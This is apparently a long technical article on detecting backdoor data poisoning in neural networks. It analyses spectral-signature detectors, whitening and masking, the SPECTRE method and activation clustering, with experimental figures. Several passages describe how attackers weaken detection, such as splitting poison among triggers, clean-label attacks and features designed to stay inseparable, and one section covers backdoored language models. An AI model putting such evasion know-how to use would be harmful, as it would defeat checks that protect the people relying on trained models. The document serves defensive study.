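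Raising the poisoning rate doesn't help detection much when the poisoned and clean samples have nearly the same mean in feature space. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) applied the method to poisoned code samples that contained no explicit trigger. Detection tended to improve as the poisoning rate rose, but the best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 0.34 out of 1, at 20% poisoning. Without a shared pattern, there is no obvious reason for these samples' features to shift by the same vector.

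### Attack strength as a ratio of variances

In Seddik and Seddik's theory, the quantities πα² and πα⁴ govern attack success. They resemble the between-component variance because each is a poison fraction multiplied by the square of a shift. What follows is inferred from their formulas; they do not state it themselves.

When poison is rare and the trigger strong, the attack success rate rises with a fraction F between 0 and 1. If A is the trigger's size in units of the data's spread, F = πA²/(πA² + 2) in the linear regime and F = πA⁴/(πA⁴ + 4) with feature learning. In both regimes, F = R/(1 + R), where R is the ratio of between-component to within-component variance. Poisoned samples make up a fraction π/2 of the whole training set. Along the trigger direction, they lie a distance A from the clean data, which have a variance of 1, so R = πA²/2 in the linear regime. With feature learning,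 the shift in the squared feature ½(u·x)² is A²/2 and clean inputs have a variance of 1/2, so R = (π/2)(A²/2)²/(1/2) = πA⁴/4.

On this reading, attack success and detection both grow with the variance that the poison adds, but the attack has to overcome the ordinary variance along the trigger's direction, s², while the top singular vector finds the trigger only if the total variance in that direction exceeds λ₁. In the linear regime, rare poison adds about 2Rs² to the target class along a trigger that lies on an eigenvector, because its share of that class is about π, not π/2. Leaving aside the ordinary difference between the classes, the top vector finds the trigger when (1 + 2R)s² > λ₁. At R = 1, F has reached half its maximum, but the detector still misses any trigger along which the variance of the clean data is below λ₁/3.

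## What limited samples and many dimensions do to the estimate

So far we have mostly described the top singular vector of the population, as if the defender had unlimited feature vectors. In practice, the defender estimates it from a few thousand images, each with thousands of features. Hayase and colleagues report 4,096 feature dimensions and 5,000 training images per label for their CIFAR-10 networks. Tran and colleagues' network probably also has 4,096 feature dimensions, since its late layers have 64 filters and each would produce an 8×8 grid of activations.

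If a class contains no poison and has the same variance σ² in every direction, 5,500 images give the variance along any direction chosen in advance to within about 2%. But the top singular vector is the direction with the largest sample variance in a 4,096-dimensional space, and some directions will have a large sample variance by chance. *PCA in High Dimensions* (Johnstone and Paul, 2018) reviews the law that describes this effect. With d dimensions, n samples and γ = d/n, the sample variances along the singular vectors spread out between (1 − √γ)²σ² and (1 + √γ)²σ². For d = 4,096 and n = 5,500, γ is 0.745 and the range is from 0.02σ² to 3.47σ². The defender therefore finds a direction that seems to have about three and a half times the true variance, even though all directions have the same variance, and a real mean shift has to be distinguished from this sampling effect.

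### The 2018 guarantee for finite samples

Tran and colleagues prove a finite-sample version of their population lemma in an appendix. It applies when ε is below 1/4, n is at least of order d log n/ε, and

‖Δ‖² ≥ 10σ²/ε.

Then, with probability at least 9/10, the top eigenvector of the sample covariance separates the two components in the lemma's sense. The result also assumes that no feature vector lies too far from its component's mean, relative to the typical distance.

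The proof shows that with enough samples, neither component's sample variance exceeds 1.25σ² in any direction. The lemma then applies to the sample itself, with its constant raised from 6 to 7.5. The stated constant of 10 is large enough to also cover the factor missing from the original lemma for mixture shares up to about 12%. The required sample size contains 1/ε because the poisoned samples are a small part of the data, and there must be enough of them to estimate their covariance.

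CIFAR-10 is far too small for this guarantee. If the unstated constant were 1, the condition would require about 600,000 images with the target label at ε = 1/11, and 6.4 million at ε = 1%. But the constant is larger than 1. The concentration bound in the proof requires at least 790,000 poisoned samples in 4,096 dimensions, even with the most favourable values of its constants.

The method nevertheless worked with 500 poisoned samples, so the guarantee's conditions are much stronger than the method needs. They require an accurate covariance estimate in every direction for both components, although the detector only needs one direction to stand out.

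### When one direction stands out

We can use the spiked covariance model to calculate how much data that takes. In its simplest form, the data have variance σ² in every direction except one, which has extra variance called the spike. A target class fits this model if both components have covariance σ²I. The spike then lies along Δ, by the covariance identity, and its size relative to the noise is ℓ = ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖²/σ². With unlimited data, the top singular vector would lie along Δ for any ℓ above zero.

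A sample imposes a threshold because the effect of the shift must stand out from noise in the dot products of images' centred feature vectors. The shift makes the dot product slightly larger for two images from the same component and slightly smaller for two from different components, typically by ℓσ². Noise in the d coordinates adds a random amount of about √d σ², so a single pair is almost uninformative. Over n images, the consistent pattern grows in proportion to n, while the noise grows only in proportion to √n. The pattern therefore stands out when nℓ exceeds roughly √(nd), that is, when ℓ exceeds roughly √γ.

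Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, established that the largest sample eigenvalue changes its behaviour abruptly at such a threshold, for Gaussian data with complex-valued entries. For the direction itself, *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) credits Paul (2007), among others, with versions of the following formula. As n and d grow with γ fixed, the squared cosine between the top sample vector v and Δ tends to

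(1 − γ/ℓ²) / (1 + γ/ℓ) when ℓ > √γ,

and to zero otherwise. Below the threshold, v becomes perpendicular to Δ, as *Sparse PCA* (2024) puts it in its own summary of the result. The largest eigenvalue is no help there either, because Johnstone and Paul report that it has the same limiting distribution as it would without a spike.

If the defender knew which images were poisoned, they could estimate Δ by subtracting one sample mean from the other. The noise in that estimate would have a squared length of about dσ²/(nε(1 − ε)), so its squared cosine with Δ would be 1/(1 + γ/ℓ). This is the formula with its numerator replaced by 1, so the numerator 1 − γ/ℓ² is the factor by which not knowing the labels reduces the squared cosine. Even with the labels, the estimate is noisy. With as many dimensions as in the running example, samples of 500 and 5,000 images from identical isotropic populations would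 have means about 3σ apart.

The table shows the formula's results for d = 4,096 and n = 5,500. The last column is the length of Δ times the cosine, which is the distance between the component means along v.

| ε | Length of Δ | ℓ | Squared cosine | Angle between v and Δ | Distance between means along v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/11 | 3.2σ (threshold) | 0.86 | 0 | 90° | 0 |
| 1/11 | 5σ | 2.07 | 0.61 | 39° | 3.9σ |
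| 1/11 | 8.1σ (population lemma) | 5.45 | 0.86 | 22° | 7.5σ |
| 1% | 9.3σ (threshold) | 0.86 | 0 | 90° | 0 |
| 1% | 12σ | 1.43 | 0.42 | 50° | 7.7σ |
| 1% | 24.5σ (population lemma) | 5.94 | 0.87 | 21° | 22.8σ |

At both mixture shares, the lemma requires a shift about 2.5 times as long as the threshold. If the noise is isotropic, a shift that long is therefore easy to find in a sample of this size. At ε = 1/11, the threshold would reach the required length only if there were about 30 times as many dimensions as images.

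When 1% of the samples are poisoned (ε = 1%) and the shift is just under 9.3σ, the two components hardly overlap, and a defender who knew the direction of Δ could separate them almost perfectly. But the top singular vector contains no information about that direction. A little above the 9.3σ threshold, even a rough estimate of the direction is enough to separate them. At 12σ, the vector is 50° off, but the means are still 7.7 standard deviations apart along it.

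Collecting more clean images can make a fixed number of poisoned ones harder to find. The condition ℓ > √γ is equivalent to

(number of poisoned samples) × (1 − ε)‖Δ‖² > σ²√(dn),

and the right-hand side grows with n. With 500 poisoned samples, going from 5,000 to 50,000 clean images raises the threshold from 3.2σ to 5.4σ, assuming that the features stay the same.

The threshold ℓ = 0.86 corresponds to a true variance along Δ of only 1.86σ², well inside the noise range, which ends at 3.47σ². The threshold can be this low because the top vector can also tilt towards noise that happens to correlate with the component labels, which inflates the sample variance to (1 + ℓ)(1 + γ/ℓ)σ². At the threshold, this equals the upper end of the noise range. The transition is sharp only in the limit. For fixed d and n, *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis* (2009) describes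 a gradually increasing probability of losing the direction.

### Unequal variances and heavy tails

Real features are not isotropic. In an isotropic class with 5,000 images and 4,096 dimensions, the fluctuation formulas in Johnstone and Paul's review imply that the two largest sample variances would typically differ by less than 1%. For the clean birds, Tran and colleagues' figures give variances of 285 and 249, a 13% drop.

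Johnstone and Paul also describe extensions of the theory to unequal variances. If Δ lies along one axis of the cloud, with total variance α, and the other axes have variances s_j², the threshold condition becomes

(1/n) Σⱼ (s_j²/(α − s_j²))² < 1.

When every s_j² equals σ², this reduces to ℓ > √γ. Directions with variances far below α contribute almost nothing to the sum, so the number of dimensions that matter can be much smaller than d. Suppose 50 directions have variance σ² and the other 4,046 have variance σ²/100. At ε = 1/11, a shift along one of the 50 higher-variance directions needs a length of about 1.1σ, compared with 3.2σ when all 4,096 directions have variance σ².

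The switch condition from the population case also applies again when the variances are unequal. To meet it, a shift along one of the narrow directions must be at least about 3.5σ long, no matter how many images are collected.

This probably explains why the method removed none of Hayase and colleagues' 125 poisoned truck images. If sampling noise had determined v, and the truck and deer images varied equally along it, the method would have had only about a 1% chance of removing none.

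The shift of 68 calculated for the bird network is the distance between two sample means, so sampling noise increases it. The size of the increase depends on the total variance over all directions, which Tran and colleagues don't report. If the effective dimension is low because most directions have little variance, the increase is small. Noise can't account for the whole shift, because adding 500 random birds would not have raised the largest variance from 285 to 473.

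The phase transition doesn't need Gaussian data, and Johnstone and Paul cite a proof that assumes only finite fourth moments. But when the data have heavy tails, a few extreme images can still dominate a finite sample. In 4,096 isotropic dimensions, a typical image lies about 64σ from the mean. One image at three times that distance adds 6.7σ² to the sample variance along its own direction, more than the 5.45σ² that 500 poisoned images add at the lemma's minimum distance.

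The University of Washington lecture notes point out that bounded population variance doesn't guarantee bounded sample variance. Their remedy is to set aside a fraction ε of the points. With on the order of d log d/ε samples, this fraction can, with high probability, be chosen so that the remaining points have bounded covariance. The discarded points then count as additional outliers. For a backdoor detector, this means extreme clean images can use up part of the removal budget or, if there are enough of them, determine the top singular vector.

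### What no method can recover

When the top singular vector fails, another method might still succeed. Researchers have studied how well any method could do on Gaussian mixtures, even with unlimited computing time, given the mixture share and the noise level.

Miolane (2018), in *Phase transitions in spiked matrix estimation*, answers this for a simpler problem with unequal groups. The data are a symmetric matrix with one noisy entry for each pair of points, similar to the dot products above, and the groups have shares p and 1 − p. A signal-to-noise ratio λ sets the difficulty, and spectral methods need λ > 1. At p = 0.05, there are three ranges:

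- Below about 0.6, no method can recover the groups better than guessing.
- Between 0.6 and 1, recovery is possible in principle, but both spectral methods and approximate message passing fail. The latter is an iterative algorithm that uses the known group sizes.
- Above 1, both methods do better than guessing, and message passing reaches the best possible accuracy.

The limits on what is possible and the performance of the two algorithms are proven, but the claim that every fast algorithm fails in the middle range is a conjecture. It rests on the belief that message passing is the best fast algorithm. The middle range exists only when the smaller group's share is below about 21%, so it matters for backdoors, where the poisoned component is usually small.

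*Fundamental Limits of Low-Rank Matrix Estimation with Diverging Aspect Ratios* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) connects this problem to feature vectors. It writes a mixture of two Gaussians with the same known covariance as a spiked model and proves that, for certain ranges of d much larger than n, this becomes equivalent to the symmetric problem. In this article's notation, λ corresponds to ℓ²/γ. At ε = 5%, the limit for any method is then a shift about 12% shorter than the spectral threshold, so the top singular vector is close to optimal in this setting.

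CIFAR-10 features have slightly fewer dimensions than images, which puts them outside that regime. Lesieur, De Bacco and colleagues (2016), in *Phase transitions and optimal algorithms in high-dimensional Gaussian mixture clustering*, treat d and n of similar size, but only for clusters of equal size. Using non-rigorous methods from physics, they find no gap between the possible and the easy for two clusters. A gap opens only above 4 + 2√(n/d) clusters, or about 6.3 here. Extending their calculation to two unequal groups suggests a gap whenever

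1/(ε(1 − ε)) > 6 + 2√(n/d).

When d is much larger than n, this gives Miolane's 21%. For 4,096 dimensions and 5,500 images, it gives about 14%, which would put the running example, at 9.1%, inside the range where a gap exists. This is a heuristic extension rather than a published theorem, and it doesn't give the width of the gap.

A defender needs the labels more than the vector Δ, and the labels can be easier to recover. Montanari and Wu prove that when d is much larger than n, there is a range of signal strengths in which partial recovery of the labels is possible but no estimate of the centres beats a trivial one. The spectral formula shows the same effect. Exchanging the roles of images and coordinates gives the squared correlation between the images' positions along v and their true labels:

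(1 − γ/ℓ²) / (1 + 1/ℓ).

With 100 times as many dimensions as images and ℓ = 20, the top vector is 69° away from Δ, but the images' projections onto it have a squared correlation of 0.71 with the labels.

*Optimality of Spectral Clustering in the Gaussian Mixture Model* (2019) proves that spectral clustering reaches the best possible error rate for isotropic mixtures with strong enough separation. This guarantee doesn't extend to unequal variances, and *Spectral clustering in the Gaussian mixture block model* (2023) points out that spectral algorithms can fail on non-spherical Gaussians even with access to the true mixture. That failure comes from the choice of statistic, and a method that accounts for the covariance may succeed on the same data.

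The impossibility results also apply only to a model whose components differ in their means and nothing else. If the triggered airplanes had collapsed to a tight cluster, their small spread would make them detectable even if the mean shift were below the threshold. A defender can also look at the images themselves, where the grey pixel is always in the same place.

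## Whitening when the shift lies in a low-variance direction

Suppose the clean images of a class form a cloud in a plane, with horizontal variance 25 and vertical variance 1. The poisoned images have the same spread but lie 6 units higher. That is six vertical standard deviations, so a horizontal line halfway between the groups separates them almost perfectly. If a fraction ε = 1/11 of the images are poisoned, the shift adds (10/121) × 36 ≈ 3 to the vertical variance, for a total of about 4. The horizontal variance is still 25, so the top singular vector is horizontal, and both groups have the same distribution along it. If the defender removes the 750 highest-scoring images out of 5,500, they will include about 68 of the 500 poisoned ones, the same number expected from removing 750 images at random.

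Dividing each coordinate by its clean standard deviation makes the clean cloud round, with variance 1 in every direction. The poisoned group still lies 6 units above it. Across the clean and poisoned images together, the vertical variance is 4 and the horizontal variance is 1, so the top singular vector is vertical and the poisoned images have the highest scores. This rescaling is called whitening. For a cloud whose axes don't line up with the coordinates, whitening replaces each feature vector x by Σ^(−1/2)(x − μ), where μ and Σ are the clean mean and covariance.

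### The Mahalanobis distance of the shift

Whitening turns the mean shift Δ into Σ^(−1/2)Δ, whose length is the Mahalanobis distance

M = √(ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ).

In the plane, a vertical shift of 6 has M = 6 and a horizontal shift of 6 has M = 1.2. M is also the largest number of clean standard deviations between the two means along any single direction. The best direction is Σ⁻¹Δ, which can differ a lot from Δ. For a shift of (6, 6), the means are 2.4 standard deviations apart along Δ and 6.1 apart along Σ⁻¹Δ, which is nearly vertical. A defender who knew Δ exactly would still need the covariance to find the best direction.

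If both components have covariance Σ, the whitened class has variance 1 + ε(1−ε)M² along the shift and 1 in every other direction. With unlimited data, the top singular vector aligns with the shift, however small the shift is. The variance of the clean data in other directions no longer matters, so the defender can also find shifts in the low-variance directions where a trigger of a given strength does the most damage.

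The 2018 networks had shifts of this kind. The limits derived earlier on the clean variance along Δ imply that M was at least 6.8 for the birds and 7.5 for the cats.

### Why the class's own covariance hides the shift

The defender doesn't know the clean covariance and can substitute the covariance of the whole class, but the poisoned samples inflate that covariance along the direction of their shift.

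A short calculation shows how much this costs. After whitening with its own covariance, the class has variance 1 in every direction. Let D be the distance from the class mean to the poisoned mean. Along that direction, the poisoned samples contribute at least εD² to the variance. The clean mean has to balance them on the other side, at a distance of εD/(1−ε), which contributes at least ε²D²/(1−ε) more. The two contributions add up to εD²/(1−ε), and the total can't exceed 1, so

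D² ≤ (1−ε)/ε.

At ε = 1/11 the cap is 10, however far the trigger moves the features. Statisticians call this effect masking. The exact value is

D² = (1−ε)²q / (1 + ε(1−ε)q), with q = ΔᵀA⁻¹Δ,

where A = (1−ε)Σ_D + εΣ_W is the average within-component covariance. In the plane, q = 36 and D² is 7.5. A shift ten times as long raises D² only to 9.97. With the clean covariance, the same two squared distances are 30 and 2,975.

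A squared distance of 10 is hard to detect when there are many features. In 60 whitened dimensions, clean images with Gaussian features have an average squared distance from the mean of about 60, with a standard deviation of about 11.

The top singular vector fares worse still, because a class with the same variance in every direction has no top direction. Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, use this fact in an argument that two simpler filters fail. They place all the poison at one point along a direction where the clean data vary little. Without whitening, they can make the top vector almost perpendicular to the poison by increasing the clean variance elsewhere. With ordinary whitening, the top vector is no better than a random direction. (They bound the cosine between that vector and the right direction by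 2/d. For a random direction, the typical cosine is 1/√d, or 1/64 in 4,096 dimensions, which is still small enough for their conclusion.)

### Estimating the clean spread from poisoned data

SPECTRE, the method by Hayase and colleagues, estimates the clean mean and covariance while the poison is still in the data. It first centres the feature vectors of the target label and projects them onto their top k singular vectors. It then applies a robust estimator by Diakonikolas and colleagues, which works as follows:

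1. Split the images into two halves, pair them off, subtract one member of each pair from the other and divide by √2. The differences have mean zero and, for clean pairs, the clean covariance.
2. Compute the covariance of the differences, and look for the quadratic function of the data whose variance most exceeds what a Gaussian with that covariance would give.
3. If the excess is large, remove the points where this function takes extreme values and return to step 2. Otherwise, accept the covariance.
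4. Whiten the images with it, and estimate the mean by a similar search for directions with too much variance.

The quadratic functions get around masking because fourth powers can distinguish a class with a distant poisoned group from a clean class that happens to vary more in that direction, which variance alone cannot do. For a Gaussian scaled to variance 1, the average fourth power is 3. If the poisoned group is far enough away that the spread within the groups is negligible, the average fourth power of the scaled differences is 1/(2ε(1−ε)), or about 6 at ε = 1/11. The estimator treats this excess over 3 as a sign of contamination.

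Projecting to k dimensions is necessary because the estimator's guarantee requires on the order of d²/ε² samples. For 4,096 features and ε = 1/11, that would be about 2 billion images, even with a constant of 1 and no logarithmic factors. With k = 60, it is still about 436,000, so the guarantee doesn't cover experiments with 5,500 images.

The projection also brings back part of the original problem, because SPECTRE keeps only the k directions in which the pooled class has the most variance. When the shift lies along one of the cloud's axes, the variance along that axis no longer has to be the largest, but it must be among the k largest, or the projection removes the shift before the whitening.

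### Scoring the whitened samples

Let z be a whitened feature vector measured from the estimated clean mean, and let S be the average of zzᵀ over the class. If the estimates were perfect and the class contained no poison, S would be the identity matrix I. Hayase and colleagues score each image by

τ(z) = zᵀQz / tr(Q), where Q = exp( α(S − I) / (‖S‖ − 1) ).

Here ‖S‖ is the largest eigenvalue of S, tr(Q) is the sum of Q's eigenvalues, and α is a setting unrelated to trigger strength. Q has the same eigenvectors as S and weights each of these directions by exp(αe/e_max), where e is the excess variance along that direction and e_max is the largest excess. The name "quantum entropy score" comes from an optimisation problem that Q/tr(Q) solves.

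At α = 0 every direction has weight 1, and the score is the squared norm ‖z‖²/k. As α goes to infinity, all the weight moves to the top singular vector v, and the score becomes the squared projection (v·z)². Hayase and colleagues use α = 4, which gives the top direction e⁴ ≈ 55 times the weight of a direction with no excess. If k = 60 and only one direction has excess, that direction gets about 48% of the total weight.

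Measuring from an accurate clean mean, and not from the class mean, also removes the factor 1 − 2ε that weakened the 2018 score.

Neither limit of the score works for every attack. The table shows how many poisoned images remain after removing 1.5 times as many images as the attacker inserted.

| Attack | Poisoned images | Left with squared norm | Left with α = 4 | Left with squared projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
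| One pixel | 500 | 3 | 0 | 118 |
| Poison split between two pixels | 250 | 69 | 30 | 97 |
| Poison split among three pixels | 62 | 22 | 5 | 5 |

The first row does not fit the simplest mean-shift account. If the two components had the same covariance, all the excess variance would lie along the whitened shift, and the squared projection should do best. But in that network, the top vector after whitening was 35.7° from the difference between the means. Hayase and colleagues found that the poisoned images varied widely along many directions, and the squared norm picks up that spread. The spread could come from displacements that differ between images, or from ordinary differences among trucks that have no counterpart among deer. Either way, the detector used more than a difference in means. With only 62 poisoned images, they had high variance along a single direction, and projecting onto that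 direction worked as well as the combined score.

### Choosing the number of dimensions

No fixed number of dimensions k works for all attacks. If k is too small, the projection drops the shift from a weak attack. With 31 poisoned images split between two pixels, SPECTRE needed at least about 85 dimensions. If k is too large, the projection includes directions in which the clean data have heavy tails, and the covariance estimate breaks down. In one attack with 500 poisoned images, k had to be 55 or less, and SPECTRE could fail completely at k = 60.

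The defender can't count the poisoned images removed, so SPECTRE chooses k indirectly. For each k, it removes the suspects, computes the covariance of the remaining images, whitens the whole class with that covariance and averages the scores. If the suspects were the poison, they now lie far from the rest and the average is high. SPECTRE picks the k with the highest average. Across the attacks, this rule removed 98.2% of the poison on average and 87.1% in the worst case, almost matching the best k chosen with knowledge of which images were poisoned (98.6% and 90.3%). A fixed k of 20 averaged 76.5% and removed nothing in its worst case, while k = 100 averaged 86.8% with a worst case of 4%.

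The same average identifies the target label, because it is highest for the class that contains the poison. The rule picked the right label in every attack that succeeded more than 33% of the time. SPECTRE therefore only has to discard images from one class.

### What robust whitening adds

Hayase and colleagues also ran their pipeline without whitening, and with ordinary whitening, which uses the covariance of the whole projected class. Each entry in the table is the number of poisoned images removed.

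| Attack | Poisoned images | No whitening | Ordinary whitening | Robust whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 471 | 471 | 500 |
| One pixel | 250 | 131 | 203 | 249 |
| One pixel | 125 | 0 | 51 | 124 |
| Three pixels | 500 | 153 | 336 | 490 |
| Three pixels | 125 | 0 | 37 | 123 |
| One periodic pattern | 500 | 19 | 421 | 493 |
| Two periodic patterns | 500 | 457 | 407 | 493 |
| Two periodic patterns | 125 | 0 | 0 | 124 |

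Ordinary whitening does much better than the argument by Wang and colleagues would suggest. In the one-pixel class with 250 poisoned images, it caught 203, compared with about 18 for random removal. The argument doesn't apply directly because it puts all the poison at a single point and scores images along one direction. The cap of (1−ε)/ε limits the poisoned mean, but individual poisoned images can lie much farther out. Since the average squared distance over the whole class is exactly k, the average over the poisoned images can reach almost k/ε, so a poisoned group with a wide spread can still stand out. With k = 20 and 250 poisoned images, k/ε is 420, while the cap on the mean is 20.

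Ordinary whitening is limited by more than masking. As the number of poisoned images fell from 500 to 250 to 125, the share of one-pixel poison removed fell from 94% to 81% to 41%, even though the cap rose from 10 to 20 to 40, which should make a shift of fixed size easier to see. Networks trained on less poison probably respond less strongly to the trigger. The removal budget also shrinks with the amount of poison, so the same few extreme clean images use up a larger share of it.

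SPECTRE's advantage over the original top-vector method is clearest after retraining. With 500 one-pixel images, attack success fell to 0.4% with the top-vector method and 0.0% with SPECTRE. With 250 images, it was 88.0% with the top-vector method and 0.1% with SPECTRE. In smaller attacks, SPECTRE removed 59 of 62 poisoned images and 30 of 31. It removed none of 15, but 15 were too few to implant the backdoor. These figures come from one poisoned network and one retraining per defence, but the difference at 250 images is too large to be explained by chance variation between runs.

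### Splitting the poison among several triggers

An attacker can weaken the spectral signature by dividing the poisoned images into m groups and giving each group its own trigger. At test time the attacker applies all m triggers at once. With 250 poisoned images split between two single-pixel triggers, either trigger alone would be fairly weak (one gave 58.8% attack success), but the two together gave 88.8%.

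Suppose the m groups have shifts of equal length L in perpendicular directions. The overall mean shift then has squared length L²/m, and the poison adds variance ε(1−ε)L²/m along it. In each of the other m − 1 directions spanned by the shifts, the added variance is slightly larger, εL²/m. Splitting therefore helps the attacker by spreading the added variance over m directions, which reduces it in each by a factor of about m. The top singular vector may then point along the difference between two triggers, with the clean images falling between the two triggered groups.

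With two pixels and 500 poisoned images, the top-vector method removed 172 poisoned images, and attack success after retraining was 91.4%. With a single pixel, it removed 471. SPECTRE removed 495 in the two-pixel case and reduced attack success to 0.0%. With three pixels, SPECTRE removed 486, compared with 147 for the top-vector method. In plots of the whitened two-pixel features, the poisoned images form several distinct clusters, so a single mean shift describes them poorly even though SPECTRE finds them.

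Splitting the poison between triggers doesn't always prevent the top-vector method from detecting it. When Hayase and colleagues divided 500 poisoned images between a horizontal and a vertical periodic pattern, the method removed 176 of them, compared with 19 when they used one pattern. The perpendicular-shift calculation assumes that each group moves as far as it would with a single trigger, which training doesn't guarantee.

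### Label-consistent attacks

Hayase and colleagues also tested clean-label attacks, which they call label-consistent. The attacker makes images of deer hard to recognise and adds a black-and-white patch in each corner, to encourage the network to rely on the patches. The attacker distorts the images with one of two kinds of small adversarial change to the pixels, or with blends made by an image generator.

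SPECTRE removed every poisoned image in all versions with 62 or more. The top-vector method removed none when there were 62, although one of those attacks succeeded 85.6% of the time. With 250 poisoned images, the top-vector method removed all of them for both kinds of adversarial change but only 47 for the generated blends. These attacks have no gap between source and target classes, so the signal must come from the patches, the distortion, and whatever distinguishes the images the attacker picked. The results don't show how much each contributes.

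### A guarantee under Gaussian assumptions

Hayase and colleagues gave no proof that SPECTRE finds the poison. Wang and colleagues supplied one for a simplified version that scores images by the squared projection. They assume that both components are Gaussian and that the poisoned covariance, measured in units of the clean one, is at most ξ < 1 in every direction. If the number of samples is of order d²/ε³ up to logarithmic factors, ε is small enough and

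M ≥ c√(log(1/ε) + ξ),

then with probability at least 9/10 the filter reduces the poisoned share from ε to a multiple of ε³. Higher powers are possible with a larger constant c.

Applied to whitened data, the lemma by Tran and colleagues would require M² to be of order 1/ε, whereas here order log(1/ε) is enough. At ε = 1%, ignoring constants, these are 100 and 4.6. The robust estimate of the clean covariance can be wrong by about ε log(1/ε), while the shift adds a variance of about εM². Both have a factor of ε, so the comparison reduces to M² against log(1/ε). The lemma has to cover any distribution with bounded variance, and assuming a Gaussian allows a much smaller M².

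The proof requires ξ < 1, which means that the poisoned samples spread less than the clean ones in every direction. In the one-pixel network with 500 poisoned images, where SPECTRE has its best results, the poisoned samples spread more in many directions, so the proof doesn't cover that case.

### Where SPECTRE fails

Hayase and colleagues report some failures in their appendix, which covers nine other pairs of classes. When the trigger was a single pixel, SPECTRE removed at least 493 of 500 poisoned images for every pair, and at least 118 when there were 125. With three pixels and 125 poisoned images, it removed none of the deer labelled "automobile", none of the frogs labelled "bird" and one of the dogs labelled "cat". After retraining, the attacks succeeded 34.6%, 21.1% and 66.8% of the time, respectively. Even with 500 poisoned images, 126 of the airplanes labelled "truck" remained, and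 the attack succeeded 57.6% of the time. They suspect that in these cases the network merges clean and poisoned representations before the layer they examined, and if so, rescaling that layer cannot recover the difference.

Independent comparisons show a more modest advantage for whitening. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022) starts from attacks that succeed more than 90% of the time. A patch trigger's success rate fell to 0.8% after SPECTRE, which uses whitening, and to 0.6% after the plain top-vector method. For a trigger blended faintly into the whole image, the rates were 2.4% and 7.3%. Whitening helped against the blended trigger but made no practical difference against the patch, where the plain method already worked.

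Whitening can enlarge a small separation between poisoned and clean features, but it can't create one. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) designed attacks to keep these features together, and report in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* that the attacks get past detectors of this family.

Wang and colleagues found a different kind of failure in federated learning, where many clients train a shared model on their own data. They applied SPECTRE to each client's average feature vector for the target label. With 15% of clients malicious, attack success still reached 75.8% on CIFAR-10 and 99.0% on handwritten characters, because a few poisoned updates passed the filter in each round and their effect accumulated. Attack success fell to 1.4% and 0.7% when they used the same filter with a second model, which trains only on filtered updates, stops training early and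 rechecks any input that the first model assigns to the target class.

### What the method needs to know

Masking disappears if the defender has separate data known to be clean. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this approach on language models trained to answer correctly when some names appear in the prompt and to use a faulty rule when others do. They whitened the activations with the covariance of trusted examples and applied a modified quantum entropy score. The AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous prompt scores higher than a normal one (0.5 is chance), averaged 0.936 for Mistral 7B but only 0.791 for Llama 3.1 8B. The trusted questions were also easier than the test questions, so some of the variation the detector flagged could have come from difficulty. Trusted data solve the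 estimation problem only if they vary in the same way as the clean data under test.

SPECTRE has no such data and relies on assumptions instead. It needs an estimate of the number of poisoned images, both for the robust estimator and to decide how many to remove. Hayase and colleagues supplied the true number. The share of poison removed changed little once the budget exceeded that number, so the main harm from a moderate overestimate is the loss of clean images.

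Whitening also assumes that the clean data roughly follow a single Gaussian. If a small natural subgroup differs from the rest of its class in a low-variance direction, whitening would enlarge that difference too, and the subgroup would look the same as poisoned data.

Finally, the poison must be a fairly small minority. When the two groups are very far apart, the average fourth power of the scaled differences falls to the Gaussian value of 3 at ε ≈ 21%, or about 1,340 poisoned images beside 5,000 clean ones. The estimator then loses its main sign of contamination along the shift. This isn't a hard limit, because a poisoned group with an unusual spread leaves other signs. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on handwritten characters, filtering still helped when 45% of the clients were malicious.

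*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.545 for spectral scoring without whitening, at 10% poisoning on CIFAR-10, but doesn't explain why it is so low. A poisoned share near one half could also explain this result. If the 10% is a fraction of the whole training set and there is one target class, about half of that class is poisoned (ε ≈ 1/2), and squared distance from the class mean can't separate the components. Whitening wouldn't change that. Measuring distance from the clean mean would, but the defender would first have to know which half of the class is clean.

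## Clustering and fitting two components

The detectors described so far score each image and remove a set number of the highest scorers, so the defender has to guess how many images are poisoned. Clustering instead divides the target class into groups whose sizes depend on the data. If the class consists of two components with different means, the best division into two groups may separate the clean images from the poisoned ones.

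### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues apply this idea after training a network on the untrusted data. Their method has five steps:

1. Run every training image through the network and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
2. Group these feature vectors by label.
3. Reduce each group to 10 dimensions with independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions along which the data vary independently of one another.
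4. Split each group into two clusters with k-means, setting k = 2. This algorithm places two centres, assigns each point to the nearer one, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing.
5. Test whether either cluster is poisoned.

On handwritten digits with 10% poison, the two clusters matched the clean and poisoned images with 99.97% accuracy, and the results at 15% and 33% were nearly identical. Clustering the raw images the same way gave only 58.6% accuracy at 10%, so the separation comes from the learned features. Accuracy was 100% on road signs at 15% and 33% poison and on film reviews at 10%. All of these attacks used a sizable share of poison, 10% or more. On the road signs, the backdoor didn't take hold at all when poisoned images made up 10% or less of the target class.

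2-means splits any class into two clusters, so a split is not evidence of poison. In the clean classes, the split ranged from 47/53% of the images to 30/70%. The defender needs a further test, and Chen and colleagues tried three.

The most reliable test was exclusionary reclassification. The defender trains a new network without the suspect cluster and uses it to classify the cluster's images. Clean images should mostly get their own label, while poisoned images should get the label of their source class. The defender treats the cluster as poisoned if the network assigns more of its images to some other class than to their own label. The test gave the right answer for all ten classes in the comparison, both with and without poison, but it requires another training run.

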